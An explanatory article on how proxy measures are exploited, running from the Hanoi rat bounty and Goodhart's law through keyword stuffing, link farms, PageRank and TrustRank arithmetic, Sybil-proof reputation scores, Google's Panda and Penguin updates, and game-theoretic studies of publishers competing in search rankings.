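# Exploitation of proxy measures in rankings and optimised systems

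## What proxies are and how they are exploited

Many systems that rank, reward or train something cannot measure what their makers want. The makers of a search engine want useful pages at the top, but a program cannot count usefulness, so the engine scores things it can count, such as the words on a page and the links that lead to it. Such a measurable stand-in is usually called a *proxy*. People who profit from a high score look for ways to raise it, and some of the ways they find add nothing useful. The makers then change how the score is calculated, and people look for new weaknesses. Versions of this contest occur in web search, school testing, shopping reviews, academic publishing and the training of AI systems.

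### The Hanoi rat bounty

In the spring of 1902, the French administration of Hanoi feared an outbreak of bubonic plague, and the city's new sewers were full of rats. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the city paid rat catchers for every corpse they delivered. The corpses piled up and became a nuisance, so officials began paying one cent per tail instead and opened the offer to the whole population. Thousands of tails came in. Then people noticed live rats with no tails, and officials learned that some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. When the city ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats.

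The historian Michael Vann came across the episode in a colonial archive's file of daily kill counts. He read some of them out on the radio programme Freakonomics, including 7,442 rats on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), he said that officials took about three months to discover the tailless rats. They then found rat farms in the suburban villages, and later a black market that brought rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam. It is unclear how many of the rats in the file came from farms, because Vann ties the counts to hired exterminators in one telling and to the public bounty in another, his conversation with Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. Still, the case is documented in archives, unlike the famous version, in which residents of Delhi bred cobras for a British bounty. The Week's column *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019)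 found nothing to suggest that the Delhi episode ever happened.

The parts of the story have names. The *goal* is what somebody wants, here fewer rats. The *proxy* is the quantity that they score or pay for in its place: corpses, then tails. The *designer* is whoever chooses the proxy and can change it, in this case the city administration. An *optimiser* is any person, firm or program that searches for ways to raise the proxy, and that includes the men who went down into the sewers and killed rats as the city intended. The breeders and smugglers were *exploiters*: they raised the proxy without serving the goal, and they adapted when the designer changed the rules. (John and colleagues write "regulator" for the designer and "agent" for the optimiser.)

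When the city switched from paying for corpses to paying for tails, it solved the problem of dead rats piling up at city hall. But a breeder could now collect each payment without losing the animal, and could go on breeding from it. The switch therefore lowered the *manipulation cost*, which is what an exploiter must spend to raise the proxy by a given amount.

Freakonomics reported that Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, offered $40 for each wild pig's tail from 2007. A piglet from a farm cost $5 or $10, so buying one and claiming for its tail was profitable. Local meat processors described people asking for spare tails. Rob Holtfreter, the researcher who monitored the scheme, thought some kill reports were impossible, such as 30 pigs from a sandy hill where the army drove tanks. Hunters claimed around 1,500 pigs, but the population rose. Cheating was only part of the reason, and nobody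 could say how large a part. A drought was also ending, and the post was handing out free canteen waste as bait, which fed the pigs well.

John and colleagues think that designers can rarely reward the goal itself, which in Hanoi was fewer rats, for three reasons. First, nobody can keep a running count of the rats in a sewer system, and even with a perfect count the city would not have known whom to pay for a fall. Second, nobody can foresee everything that people will do once a payment exists. Third, a designer who has to choose consistently between options must rank them in a single order, which reduces a goal with many aspects to one number.

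### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the general statement of what went wrong. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains how this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can produce it.

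The *regressional* variant can arise from noise alone. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors, so the winners turn out worse than their scores suggest. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, on which the paper builds, uses basketball as an example. Height correlates with ability and directly helps, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good as the best player, who is only 6′3″. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

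*Extremal* failures come from pushing a proxy beyond the range in which anyone checked it. For example, an anemometer may read too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. Someone who has learned from ordinary storms how much damage goes with each reading will then badly underestimate the damage from the worst storm.

In the *causal* variant, the designer's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. If a company maps wind speeds and then crowds windmills into the windiest valley, the windmills will change the wind and make the map out of date, even if the map was correct at first and the company understood it perfectly.

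Hanoi is an example of the *adversarial* variant, in which another party with different aims causes the collapse. Before the bounty, nobody bred rats, so the number of tails a person could deliver depended on how many rats they had caught. Breeding had always been another possible source of tails, and the bounty gave people a reason to use it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the Delhi legend. The designer creates the motive by paying for the proxy, and the other party finds a cause of the proxy that the designer had ignored.

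The adversarial variant is distinct because someone who profits from the error in the proxy seeks it out. Random error stays much the same after the designer announces a rule, and a designer who has studied a faulty instrument can correct for its consistent fault. Exploiters respond to what the designer has just done, so past data are a poor guide to the error they will add. They can also make a rare flaw more common. A flaw that affected one page in a million on the day of launch will affect many more once pages that use it earn money.

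Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of the case in which the exploiter already has its own goal. The designer selects on a score M = G + X, where G is the designer's goal and X is the error. The exploiter wants A and, knowing how the designer scores, prepares cases in which A × X is high. For a search engine, G might be a page's usefulness, A the advertising money it brings its owner, and X anything that raises the score without making the page more useful. If X averages zero and is independent of A, then A × X is uncorrelated with A across all pages, so choosing pages by it gains the exploiter nothing. But the designer keeps only pages with a high M, which tend to have a high X. Among those pages, A × X rises with A, so the designer's selection makes the exploiter's choice of pages profitable.

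People can exploit a proxy without malice. John and colleagues point out that those who "game" a scheme may simply be responding sensibly to incentives. They also argue that exploitation does not require intent, because random variation plus selection on the proxy will eventually produce whatever raises the proxy most efficiently. A computer program that tries millions of variations can be an optimiser in the full sense.

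### Optimisation by proxy in search

For search engines, this pattern has an older name, *optimisation by proxy*. A program with limited computing power replaces a quality that is hard to measure with an easily measured property that usually accompanies it. PageRank, the method with which Google began, scored a page by the links pointing to it and gave more weight to links from pages that themselves scored well. This worked on the early web because site owners made links for their readers, without thinking about scores, and linked to pages they found worthwhile. Once owners learned that links brought visitors, some began to make links for that purpose alone, for instance through link farms, which are groups of sites that exist to link to one another.

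Exploitation weakens the inference from proxy to quality, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there are 100 useful pages and 100 useless ones, and 80 of the useful pages and 10 of the useless ones have many links. Of the 90 heavily linked pages, 80 (89%) are useful. Exploiters then add 160 useless pages, each with many links, so only 80 of the 250 heavily linked pages (32%) are now useful. The share of useful pages with many links is still 80%, so a designer who measured only that share would see no change.

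Here too, effort is unequal, because a search engine must score an enormous number of pages and can devote very little computation to each, while an exploiter can spend days on one. The designer, however, decides every ranking and can change the rule without warning. Repeated corrections may still not make the proxy so accurate that writing a useful page becomes the easiest way to score well. A score that accurate would probably take far more computation, and the designer chose a proxy because it lacked the resources to judge quality directly.

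### Gaming and improvement

Optimisers can raise a proxy through *improvement*, which raises it by advancing the goal, or through *gaming*, which leaves the goal unchanged or worse off. John and colleagues represent this in a causal diagram where some actions affect both the proxy and the goal, and others affect only the proxy. Rewarding the proxy is meant to encourage actions that raise both, but it also draws effort into actions that raise only the proxy, which in practice often seem to take less effort. The diagram also allows for actions that serve the goal without affecting the proxy, and these may be neglected as effort moves elsewhere.

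Improving a web page can be hard to distinguish from gaming its ranking. Suppose a plumber has a page on how to mend a dripping tap, and the *ranking function*, the rule that turns the features of pages into an order, favours recently revised pages. The plumber changes the date at the top to today's. If she has just checked the instructions and confirmed that the parts are still on sale, the new date is accurate and helps readers choose, so the edit is an improvement. It is gaming if she has checked nothing. The page is identical in both cases, so a ranking function that uses only the page's contents cannot distinguish them.

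Other edits fall in between, such as a list of common questions at the foot of the page, which may help one reader in ten and waste the time of the rest. *Search engine optimisation* (SEO), the practice of changing pages or their links so that the pages rank higher, ranges from clearer headings to fakery. A designer who penalised every change made to improve a page's rank would therefore penalise many useful changes.

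### What ranking adds

The Hanoi bounty paid the same price per tail however many tails other people handed in. But in a search ranking, a page that moves up pushes another down, only one page can be first, and few searchers look far down the list.

John and colleagues describe an animal case in which, as on a results page, candidates compete for a limited number of places. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns must race to reach one. In a count from 1920, 18 newborn opossums reached the pouch to compete for 13 teats. Speed is the mother's proxy for a healthy infant, and the young are born with exceptionally strong forearms. A less healthy infant that has put its growth into its forearms will beat a healthier one that has grown evenly.

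Honest publishers face the same pressure. Suppose ten plumbers' pages compete for the three places that people read, and the owner of the fifth page uses a trick to reach second place. The third page drops to fourth, and its owner loses her customers even though she has done nothing worse than before. She can accept that or copy the trick. If all ten copy it with the same effort and the same effect, the original order returns and their effort is wasted. John and colleagues call this inflation and consider it the natural result wherever performance is judged relative to others. They suspect that it is behind rising school grades. A proxy can remain informative while it inflates, so searchers in this example lose little. They lose more when the trick is easier for some owners than for others, or when some refuse to use it, because the order then depends partly on owners' ability and willingness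 to game the ranking.

### The cycle of exploitation and response

Exploitation follows a cycle. A designer deploys a proxy, which tracks the goal reasonably well because nobody has yet had a reason to interfere with it. Someone then finds a way to exploit a weakness in it, and others copy the method, which takes much less talent than finding it. The economist Steve Levitt told Freakonomics that he doubted he would have thought of breeding rats, but hoped he would have been quick to copy a neighbour who did.

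Quality falls next, and the designer may be slow to notice because the proxy is rising. The thousands of tails looked like success to the French health authorities. According to Vann, they discovered the problem when an official visiting a village outside the city limits came across a rat farm. At Fort Benning, Holtfreter discovered it through his own trapping and tracking, which did not depend on the tails. In both places, the designer needed evidence other than the proxy to learn that the proxy had failed.

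The designer then responds with a new proxy, a check or a penalty, and the exploiters adapt. A response can make matters worse, as the change from corpses to tails did. It can also harm people who did nothing wrong, if the new rule catches an honest edit that resembles a dishonest one.

John and colleagues argue that competition or selection acting on the designer limits how far a proxy diverges from the goal, and that the failure can last for a long time where designers face little of either, as in some public institutions. For example, a company whose internal targets diverge too far from profit may go bankrupt. A search engine whose results get worse can lose its users to a competitor, if one exists and users can tell which results are better.

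## Keyword stuffing, link farms and the search engines' answers

Search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages largely by their words. A page ranked well for "camera repair" if it contained those words often, or in places that the engine weighted more heavily, such as the title, the address or the meta tags (labels in a page's code that visitors do not see). This worked for pages whose writers had never thought about search engines, because a page that mentions cameras twenty times is probably about cameras.

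An author chooses every word on a page, so manipulating a ranking based on those words took almost no effort. Site operators took up *keyword stuffing*, loading a page with hundreds of extra terms, and by May 1996 the press was calling the result "spamdexing". Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, describe a pornography site that adds thousands of keywords in a colour that visitors cannot see. Most of the words have nothing to do with pornography, so people searching for other things end up there. Another example is a page with thousands of links to host names made up of shopping terms, such as a camera's model number followed by "lens case", all on the same machine. Many engines gave words in a host name more weight than words in the text.

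Some pages existed only for search engines. A *doorway page* was full of keywords and immediately redirected visitors to the page the owner wanted them to see. With *cloaking*, the owner's server gave one page to people and a different one to the search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for the index. Large firms used such tricks too. In 2006 Google removed BMW's German site from its results because of doorway pages.

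Search companies employed people to find and remove offenders, which Gyöngyi and colleagues call very expensive and slow. They also wrote software to recognise obvious repetition. Either method could wrongly flag honest pages, because hidden text can also help blind visitors whose software reads pages aloud. Sometimes an engine stopped counting the words in question. Google announced in September 2009 that it did not use the keywords meta tag in web ranking, so it ignored honest tags as well as stuffed ones.

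### From word counts to link counts

Links looked harder to fake because other people make them. Inktomi, whose index supplied several popular search engines, kept about 100 million pages in its main index and each month dropped those with few incoming links. In 1999 search engine optimisers began building link farms to keep their clients' pages in the index. Members at first arranged link exchanges informally, but companies later began registering members and updating their link pages automatically.

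Some link farm members soon began to exploit the others, collecting links from them but hiding or never posting the links they owed in return. The farms' managers therefore had to inspect members' sites and enforce rules.

With PageRank, Google replaced the plain count with a weighted one. The score of page i is

p(i) = (1 − c)/N + c × Σ p(j)/out(j)

where N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page j that links to page i, and out(j) is the number of links on page j. The constant c, the *damping factor*, is usually 0.85. One can picture a surfer who follows a random link on the current page with probability c, and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. If every page has at least one outgoing link, a page's score is the share of time that the surfer spends there, and the average score is 1/N. A page with no incoming links gets only (1 − c)/N, or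 0.15/N, the lowest score possible.

PageRank is vulnerable to spam because its random jump gives every page a small score merely for existing. Each page can pass most of that score on, so anyone who can easily create many pages can concentrate their scores on one page. Researchers originally thought PageRank highly resistant to spam, according to Gyöngyi and colleagues, because changing a few links in one part of the web hardly affects a score that depends on the whole web.

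### The arithmetic of a link farm

Suppose a spammer wants to promote one target page and owns k farm pages, which exist only to link to it. The target links back to all of them and to nothing else. Let p be the target's score, b the score of each farm page, and λ the score that reaches the target through outside links, after damping.

Each farm page receives an equal share of what the target passes on, plus the minimum:

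b = cp/k + (1 − c)/N

The target receives the outside score, whatever the k farm pages pass on, and its own minimum:

p = λ + ckb + (1 − c)/N

Putting the first equation into the second gives p = λ + c²p + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N, and solving for p gives

p = λ/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, state the same result, but they measure λ before damping and so write cλ where this version has λ. They also prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. In the best arrangements, every farm page links only to the target, all the outside links lead to the target, and the target links only to farm pages. The target's score is the same whether it links to all of them or just one.

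With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the second term is 851/1.85, so the target scores 460/N even if no page outside the farm links to it. That is 460 times the average score and about 3,070 times the minimum. The farm also multiplies any score from outside links by 1/(1 − 0.7225), or 3.6.

Much of this comes from the target's links back to the 1,000 pages. If the target had no outgoing links, those pages would give it only 128/N. With the links, a surfer who reaches the target has a 72% chance (c²) of being there again two clicks later, and so visits it an average of 3.6 times per arrival.

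The score grows linearly with the number of farm pages, each of which adds about 0.46/N. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assume that the costs of domain registration, hosting and hardware, along with the time required, eventually limit the farm's size.

Owners could do better by cooperating. Suppose two spammers have 1,000 farm pages each, and each target drops its links to its own farm and links to the other target instead. Both targets then score 851/N, up from 460/N. The total score of all 2,002 pages is unchanged, but the farm pages, which nobody needs to find, now keep only the minimum. With more than two farms, who gains depends on how the targets are linked. In an example with ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages, linking the targets in a ring leaves the largest farm worse off than it would be alone, so a large farm's owner might charge the others for staying in a ring. If every target links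 to every other, all ten gain and the smallest farm gains most.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina say that the techniques they analyse were already in wide use among spammers. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* (2005), a trade blogger expressed disappointment with the paper after reading only the introduction, though he admitted that this was probably unfair and promised to read the rest.

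The mathematics was still useful for detection, because the structures that raise a score the most are also conspicuous. Programs that generate farms tend to give thousands of pages exactly the same number of links, which is rare on the ordinary web. A group of pages that holds nearly 1/(1 − c), or 6.7, times as much score as it receives from outside is also suspicious, though bloggers who often cite one another can produce the same pattern. Spammers could make their farms irregular and lose some score, but perhaps not much. In one example, two pages link to a third, which links to the target, and the three together add as much score as 2.7 ordinary farm pages.

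### TrustRank

If a link farm gets its score from random jumps, one answer is to stop sending jumps to farms. TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, sends every random jump to a page that a person has checked. It relies on the observation, which they call approximate isolation, that good pages seldom link to bad ones, since their authors have little reason to.

People can check only a few pages, so the procedure first selects which ones to check. The program reverses every link on the web and runs PageRank on the result, which gives high scores to pages that lead to many others. A person then inspects the highest scorers and keeps the good ones as *seeds*. Finally, the program runs PageRank again with the links in their original direction, but sends the random jumps only to the seeds, in equal shares. Trust passes from the seeds along links, weakening with each step because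 of damping, and a page with many links divides its trust among them. This division makes some sense, because people who put hundreds of links on a page probably chose each one less carefully.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tried this on the index that the AltaVista search engine held in August 2003, grouping several billion pages into 31 million sites. In the selection step, many of the top candidates were copies of the Open Directory, a large human-edited list of websites, which spammers had duplicated to attract links or to look well connected. The researchers took the top 25,000 candidates and dropped those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They checked 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178. To be kept, a site had to be free of spam and run by an identifiable body, such as a university, government department or company, so that it was unlikely to turn to spam later.

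"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" compared PageRank with TrustRank by dividing sites into 20 groups in order of PageRank, each holding 5% of the total score, and sampling 50 sites from each group. Of the 1,000 sites sampled, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group and 50% in the ninth and tenth. When sites were ranked by TrustRank and divided into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

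One of the researchers did all the checking himself after watching search companies' experts at work, and the team acknowledges that this could have introduced some bias. TrustRank also gives a score of zero to any site with no incoming links, even a good one, unless it is a seed. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links.

### Bought links and second-hand domains

For a link farm, the change is easy to work out. Farm pages no longer receive random jumps, so the (1 − c)/N terms disappear from both equations above. With λ now standing for the trust that arrives from outside, the target's score is

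p = λ/(1 − c²)

Under TrustRank, the target's score no longer depends on the number of farm pages, k. A thousand farm pages raise it no more than one does, and without outside trust they don't raise it at all. But a single page that exchanges links with the target still multiplies any outside trust by 3.6. TrustRank removed the gain that larger farms got from the random jump, but left the multiplier on outside links unchanged.

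Suppose that a page has a PageRank of 1,000/N and ten links, one of which its owner has sold to a spammer. The link passes 85/N to the spammer's target page, and the spammer's link farm raises this to 306/N, as much as 667 farm pages would contribute. If a farm page costs $1 a year and the link costs $1,000, a spammer facing ordinary PageRank will build the pages. Under TrustRank the farm pages contribute nothing, so the spammer will buy the link if the seller's page has trust to pass on.

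Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a test that computes each site's PageRank twice, once normally and once with random jumps going only to known good sites, and flags sites whose score falls sharply. On the AltaVista data it flagged 25,000 sites, around 95% of which were targets of very large farms. But the test misses targets that get most of their score from outside the farm. In a simplified version that removes only the jumps to the farm itself, a target with 1,000 farm pages and a contribution of 10/N from outside loses 93% of its score. A target with ten farm pages and 128/N from outside starts with nearly as high a score and loses about 1%.

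Spammers had several ways to get outside links without earning them. They posted their addresses on unmoderated message boards, so that a respectable site linked to them. Some built *honey pots*, pages that combined useful content, such as copies of Unix documentation, with hidden links to spam. People who linked to the documentation unknowingly raised the spam pages' scores. Google responded to the message board spam with the "nofollow" tag, which site owners use to mark links that should not count.

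Nofollow depends on the site owner's cooperation, and an owner who sells links has no reason to cooperate. It also doesn't help when somebody breaks into a trusted site and secretly adds links. Spammers also bought domain names as they expired. Other sites' links to the old owner still pointed to the same address, so the buyer could benefit from years of honest links unless the search engine noticed and stopped counting them. Networks of blogs on such domains, known in the trade as *private blog networks*, supplied links to their owners' main sites.

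The seeds were probably safe from most of this because the researchers had chosen them carefully. But trust also passes to sites two or three links away from a seed, and nobody has inspected those sites. Search companies keep their formulas secret, so it is unclear how closely any of them followed TrustRank. Still, any score that favours links from trusted sites makes those links worth buying.

### Why a score that treats everyone alike is vulnerable

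Link farms are one example of the use of fake identities, which computer scientists call Sybils, to manipulate reputation scores. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation score can resist Sybils. A score is *symmetric* if it depends only on the pattern of links, not on the pages' names. PageRank is symmetric, but TrustRank is not because it gives its seed pages special treatment.

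The theorem concerns a fixed network in which an attacker can create new identities at will. She can link her identities to one another and divide her incoming links among them, but she cannot make honest members link to her more. Loiseau (2016) distinguishes two standards of resistance in the lecture slides *Network Economics*. Under a *value-sybilproof* score, none of her identities can end up with a higher score than she started with. Under a *rank-sybilproof* score, none of them can catch up with anyone who previously ranked above her. No symmetric score is rank-sybilproof, even if she can add only one identity.

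A symmetric score, which depends only on the pattern of links, can be manipulated by anyone able to add unlimited fake pages. A spammer can use them to copy the whole network, link for link. Her copy of the top-ranked page has the same pattern of links around it as the original, so the score must rate the two equally, and her copy ties for first place. The only exception is a score that rates every page equally, which is useless for ordering search results.

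The theorem assumes that creating identities takes no effort, so one way to avoid its result is to require some effort or computing time for each one. Traupman mentions systems in which people who open an account must pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, or use up some of their computer's time. The requirement has to be light enough that honest people still join, which limits how much it can deter an attacker who earns money from each identity.

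The other approach is to give up symmetry and measure trust from a chosen starting point. *Max-flow* treats links as pipes of limited capacity and scores a page by how much trust could flow to it from a trusted page. An attacker can't raise her score by adding fake pages, because any trust that reaches them has to come through links that honest pages have made to her. According to Loiseau's slides, max-flow is nevertheless not rank-sybilproof, but Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, classify it as sybilproof in both value and rank.

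*PathRank*, which scores a page by its shortest route from the trusted page, meets both standards. An owner's fake pages cannot be nearer to the trusted page than her real page already was. She also cannot lower the rank of any page above hers, because any page that depends on hers for its shortest route is further away and already ranks below it.

Giving up symmetry is not enough by itself, because under TrustRank one fake page can still multiply a target's outside trust by 3.6, according to the formula. Stannat and colleagues point to the same weakness in personalised PageRank, a close relative of TrustRank. An attacker can exploit it by adding one fake identity and linking it to herself very strongly in both directions. They also think both standards above are too lenient. In the networks they study, members do work for one another, and an attacker can profit from many fakes with modest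 scores, even if none outranks her. Max-flow does not prevent that. A site owner who filled five places on a results page with mediocre copies would benefit similarly.

Resisting spam also makes rankings less accurate. PathRank gives a page that a thousand good sites recommend no more credit than one with a single equally direct link, so it discards much of what made links informative. Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, model ranking as a game between ranker and spammer. They identify two critical features of the game, *spam resistance* and *distortion*, which is roughly the damage that the defence does to the ranking.

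### Panda and Penguin

By 2010, search engines were also dealing with *content farms*, which published huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people were searching for. The articles were not very good, but they were on topic and many sat on established sites with real incoming links, so neither word checks nor link checks caught them.

With its Panda update of February 2011, Google tried to score quality more directly. It asked outside testers about sample sites, including whether they would trust the site with their credit card, and built software to predict which sites people would rate poorly. The resulting score was a new proxy, closer to quality than a count of words or links. It applied largely to whole sites, so many thin articles could lower the ranking of good pages on the same site. Google said that Panda noticeably changed the results of about 12% of searches in the United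 States.

Penguin followed in April 2012 and affected about 3% of searches in English, by Google's estimate. It targeted keyword stuffing and links that existed to raise a page's rank, and it made buying links riskier. When an engine ignores a bad link, the buyer loses only the price. Suppose a link costs $100, brings in $300 of business if it counts, and has a 50% chance of being detected. The buyer gains $50 on average. If detection also brings a penalty worth $200 in lost business, the same purchase loses $50 on average.

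Links were once a good proxy because other people make them, but penalising them caused trouble for the same reason. A site could now be penalised for links that a previous owner had bought or a competitor had planted. In October 2012 Google released a tool that let site owners list links they wanted it to ignore.

The private blog networks survived Penguin, and Google was still penalising sites that used them in September 2014. Their operators had learned not to link their own blogs to one another, because those links could expose the whole network. This made the networks harder to find, but the blogs lost the extra score that interlinking brings.

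## How publishers adapt in repeated ranking contests

On the live web, pages, queries and ranking functions all change at once, so it is hard to tell which edits are responses to a ranking. Researchers have therefore run small, tightly controlled contests. Several authors write a short text for the same search query, and a program ranks the texts. The authors see the ranking and their rivals' texts but are not told how the program scores them. They then revise and resubmit their texts, usually for seven to ten rounds.

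The organisers ask for good writing and discourage keyword stuffing, so the contests show what happens when authors try to rank higher through ordinary editing, without link farms or hidden text.

### The student contests

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes a ranking contest among 52 students from an information retrieval course. They competed over 31 queries for eight rounds. Each student competed on three queries, and each query had five students, except one that had six. High ranks earned credit towards the course grade. Texts could be up to 150 words long. Students could borrow passages from one another, but a complete copy was ranked last.

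No student dominated the contests. Each could win up to 24 times, but the most successful won 11, and only two never won. Few held first place for more than four rounds in a row.

The researchers then looked at texts that had lost at least four times in a row before they won. Some had started with fewer query words than the current winner and some with more, but both kinds moved towards the winner's level. Their variety of vocabulary and their share of common words such as "the" also moved towards the winner's. The students did not know that the program scored any of these features, but they changed them by imitating the winner.

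Some of this convergence was inevitable, because the researchers had selected texts that eventually won, and winning texts tended to resemble one another. In a second, more convincing test, Raifer and colleagues trained a program to predict the next winner in rounds where the winner changed. Its inputs covered how each text had changed and how similar it was to the last winner, but not how the ranking function worked. The program correctly labelled 87.8% of texts as winners or losers, compared with 75.3% for labelling every text a loser. Texts that had moved closer to the previous winner were more likely to win.

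### Why copying the winner makes sense

Raifer and colleagues also analysed the contest as a game in which publishers are the players, each chooses what text to write, and the ranking function determines who wins. The possible texts lie on a line from 0 to 1, ordered by a single property such as how often they repeat the query. The ranking score rises to a peak somewhere on the line and then falls. Publishers know there is one peak, but not where it is. In each round, the publisher ranked first gains 1 point, and any publisher that changes its text loses a tiny fraction of a point, which grows with the size of the change.

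Suppose three authors submit texts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the one at 0.5 wins. The peak must then lie between 0.2 and 0.9. If it were at 0.2 or lower, the score would fall from there on, and the text at 0.2 would have beaten the one at 0.5. The author at 0.2 therefore knows that moving down is useless but that moving up might win. The author at 0.9 has the same reason to move down, and the winner has no reason to move, so the losers close in on the winner from both sides.

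In an *equilibrium*, no party can gain by changing only its own action. Authors who don't know the ranking function can't calculate what they would gain, so Raifer and colleagues use a weaker version in which each author minimises regret, the most they could lose by a choice compared with the best choice under the true ranking function. Copying the winner in small steps is an equilibrium in this sense.

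The ranking function in the student contest did not have a single peak. The theorem therefore explains why copying is sensible for someone with little information, but does not guarantee that copying works against a particular search engine.

### When ranking by relevance backfires

Most search methods follow the *probability ranking principle*, which orders pages from most to least likely to be relevant. For a fixed collection, this order is the best one if all searchers value pages the same way and the relevance of one page does not depend on the others. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, asked whether it is still the best when publishers choose what to write in response to the ranking.

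One example is a page with several sections, some of which contain information found nowhere else. Its owner cares mainly about popular queries that match the other sections. If the page ranks low for those queries, the owner may delete the unique sections to make it more focused. Searchers who wanted the unique information can then no longer find it, even though the engine ranked every page correctly.

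In the model, a publisher earns money only when its page ranks first, and earns more when the page helps the searcher more. No publisher can profit from a useless page, so the model includes no exploiters.

When every page covers one topic and all publishers write equally well, relevance ranking does as well as any other method. Suppose two-thirds of searchers ask about topic A and the rest about topic B. If two publishers both write about A, each gets a third of all searchers. Either would still get a third by switching to B, so neither has a reason to switch, and the people asking about B find nothing. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that no ranking function can guarantee a better outcome for this mix of queries.

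Relevance ranking can fail to maximise the total benefit to searchers when a page can cover two topics. Suppose that 80 of every 100 searchers ask about A and 20 about B, and that a mixed page gives each searcher 90% of the benefit of a page focused on their topic, because they have to find the part they need. Relevance ranking puts the focused page above the mixed one, so each of two competing publishers earns most by writing only about A, whatever the other does. When both do so, 80 searchers get the full benefit and 20 get nothing, for a total of 80.

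Now suppose the engine gives a mixed page the same chance of first place as a focused page on the topic. A mixed page is then the most profitable choice, again whatever the other publisher does. All 100 searchers get 90% of the benefit, for a total of 90. The new rule does better only because it changes what publishers write. On a fixed collection of pages it would do worse, because it would sometimes show a mixed page to someone who could have had a focused one.

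The result depends on the value of mixed pages. If they are worth at most a third as much as focused ones, relevance ranking remains optimal. Ben Basat and colleagues measure this by comparing the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. They also find that relevance ranking can be suboptimal with single-topic pages when publishers write better about some topics than others. Much of their analysis covers only two publishers, and all of it assumes that searchers benefit only from the first result.

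### When the editing stops

A contest may settle down or go on for ever. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz proved for a related model that, under relevance ranking, publishers who keep making changes that improve their own results eventually reach an equilibrium.

Competing for several queries with one page can remove that stability. *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues, 2024) considers publishers who divide a page's text among several queries and want to rank first for as many as possible. The score for each query again has a single peak, but this time everyone knows where it is. Suppose two publishers compete for three queries, and the ideal page for each query gives it 60% of the text. No page can give 60% to two queries, so every page falls short on at least two. A rival can always rearrange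 its own text to win two of the three. The publishers never reach an equilibrium, because each would have to be winning at least two queries and there are only three.

With n publishers, m queries and n smaller than m, a stable state exists only if the ideal share of text is at most

1/⌈2m/n − 1⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For two publishers and three queries the limit is one half. With at least as many publishers as queries, a stable state always exists, because each publisher can specialise.

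Publishers may fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues show this with two publishers, three queries and an ideal share of exactly 50%. The publishers take turns making their *best response*, the change that benefits a publisher most given the other's current page.

| Step | First publisher's page | Second publisher's page | Queries won by whoever just moved |
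|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30%, 40%, 0% | 20%, 30%, 50% | |
| Second publisher moves | 30%, 40%, 0% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 3 |
| First publisher moves | 50%, 30%, 20% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 2 |
| Second publisher moves | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0%, 40%, 30% | 2 |

The last row is the starting position with the publishers swapped and the first and third queries exchanged, so the same moves can repeat indefinitely. But if both publishers gave 50% to each of the same two queries and nothing to the third, neither would gain by changing.

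### Rankings that reward variety

Competition makes pages alike, so a search engine might reward pages for being different. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses two established ways of doing this. Both fill the results list from the top, choosing each page partly for its relevance and partly for what it adds to the pages above it. One rewards *coverage* of aspects of the query that the higher pages treat poorly, while the other rewards *novelty*, or difference from the higher pages.

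Rewarding coverage can still produce identical pages. Suppose half the people who search for a phone care about its price and half about its camera. The best compromise is a page that treats both equally. If such a page already ranks first, price and camera still need equal coverage, so the best second page is the same compromise, and every publisher writes it. Reinman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever searchers' interests are spread symmetrically around an average. In an example where three-quarters of searchers want one thing and a quarter want another, there is no equilibrium with three publishers.

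Under the novelty rule, a page that copies a higher-ranked one gets no reward, so its publisher always has a reason to change it. Two publishers can settle on different pages, but with three there may be no stable state.

Reinman and colleagues propose ranking pages by exactly the benefit that searchers would get from each page at each position. The first publisher then has a best page whatever the others do, the second has a best page given the first, and so on. The researchers prove that this always produces at least one equilibrium. If benefit depends on novelty, all the pages in that equilibrium are different. In their simulations, publishers making small improvements to their own pages always reached a stable state.

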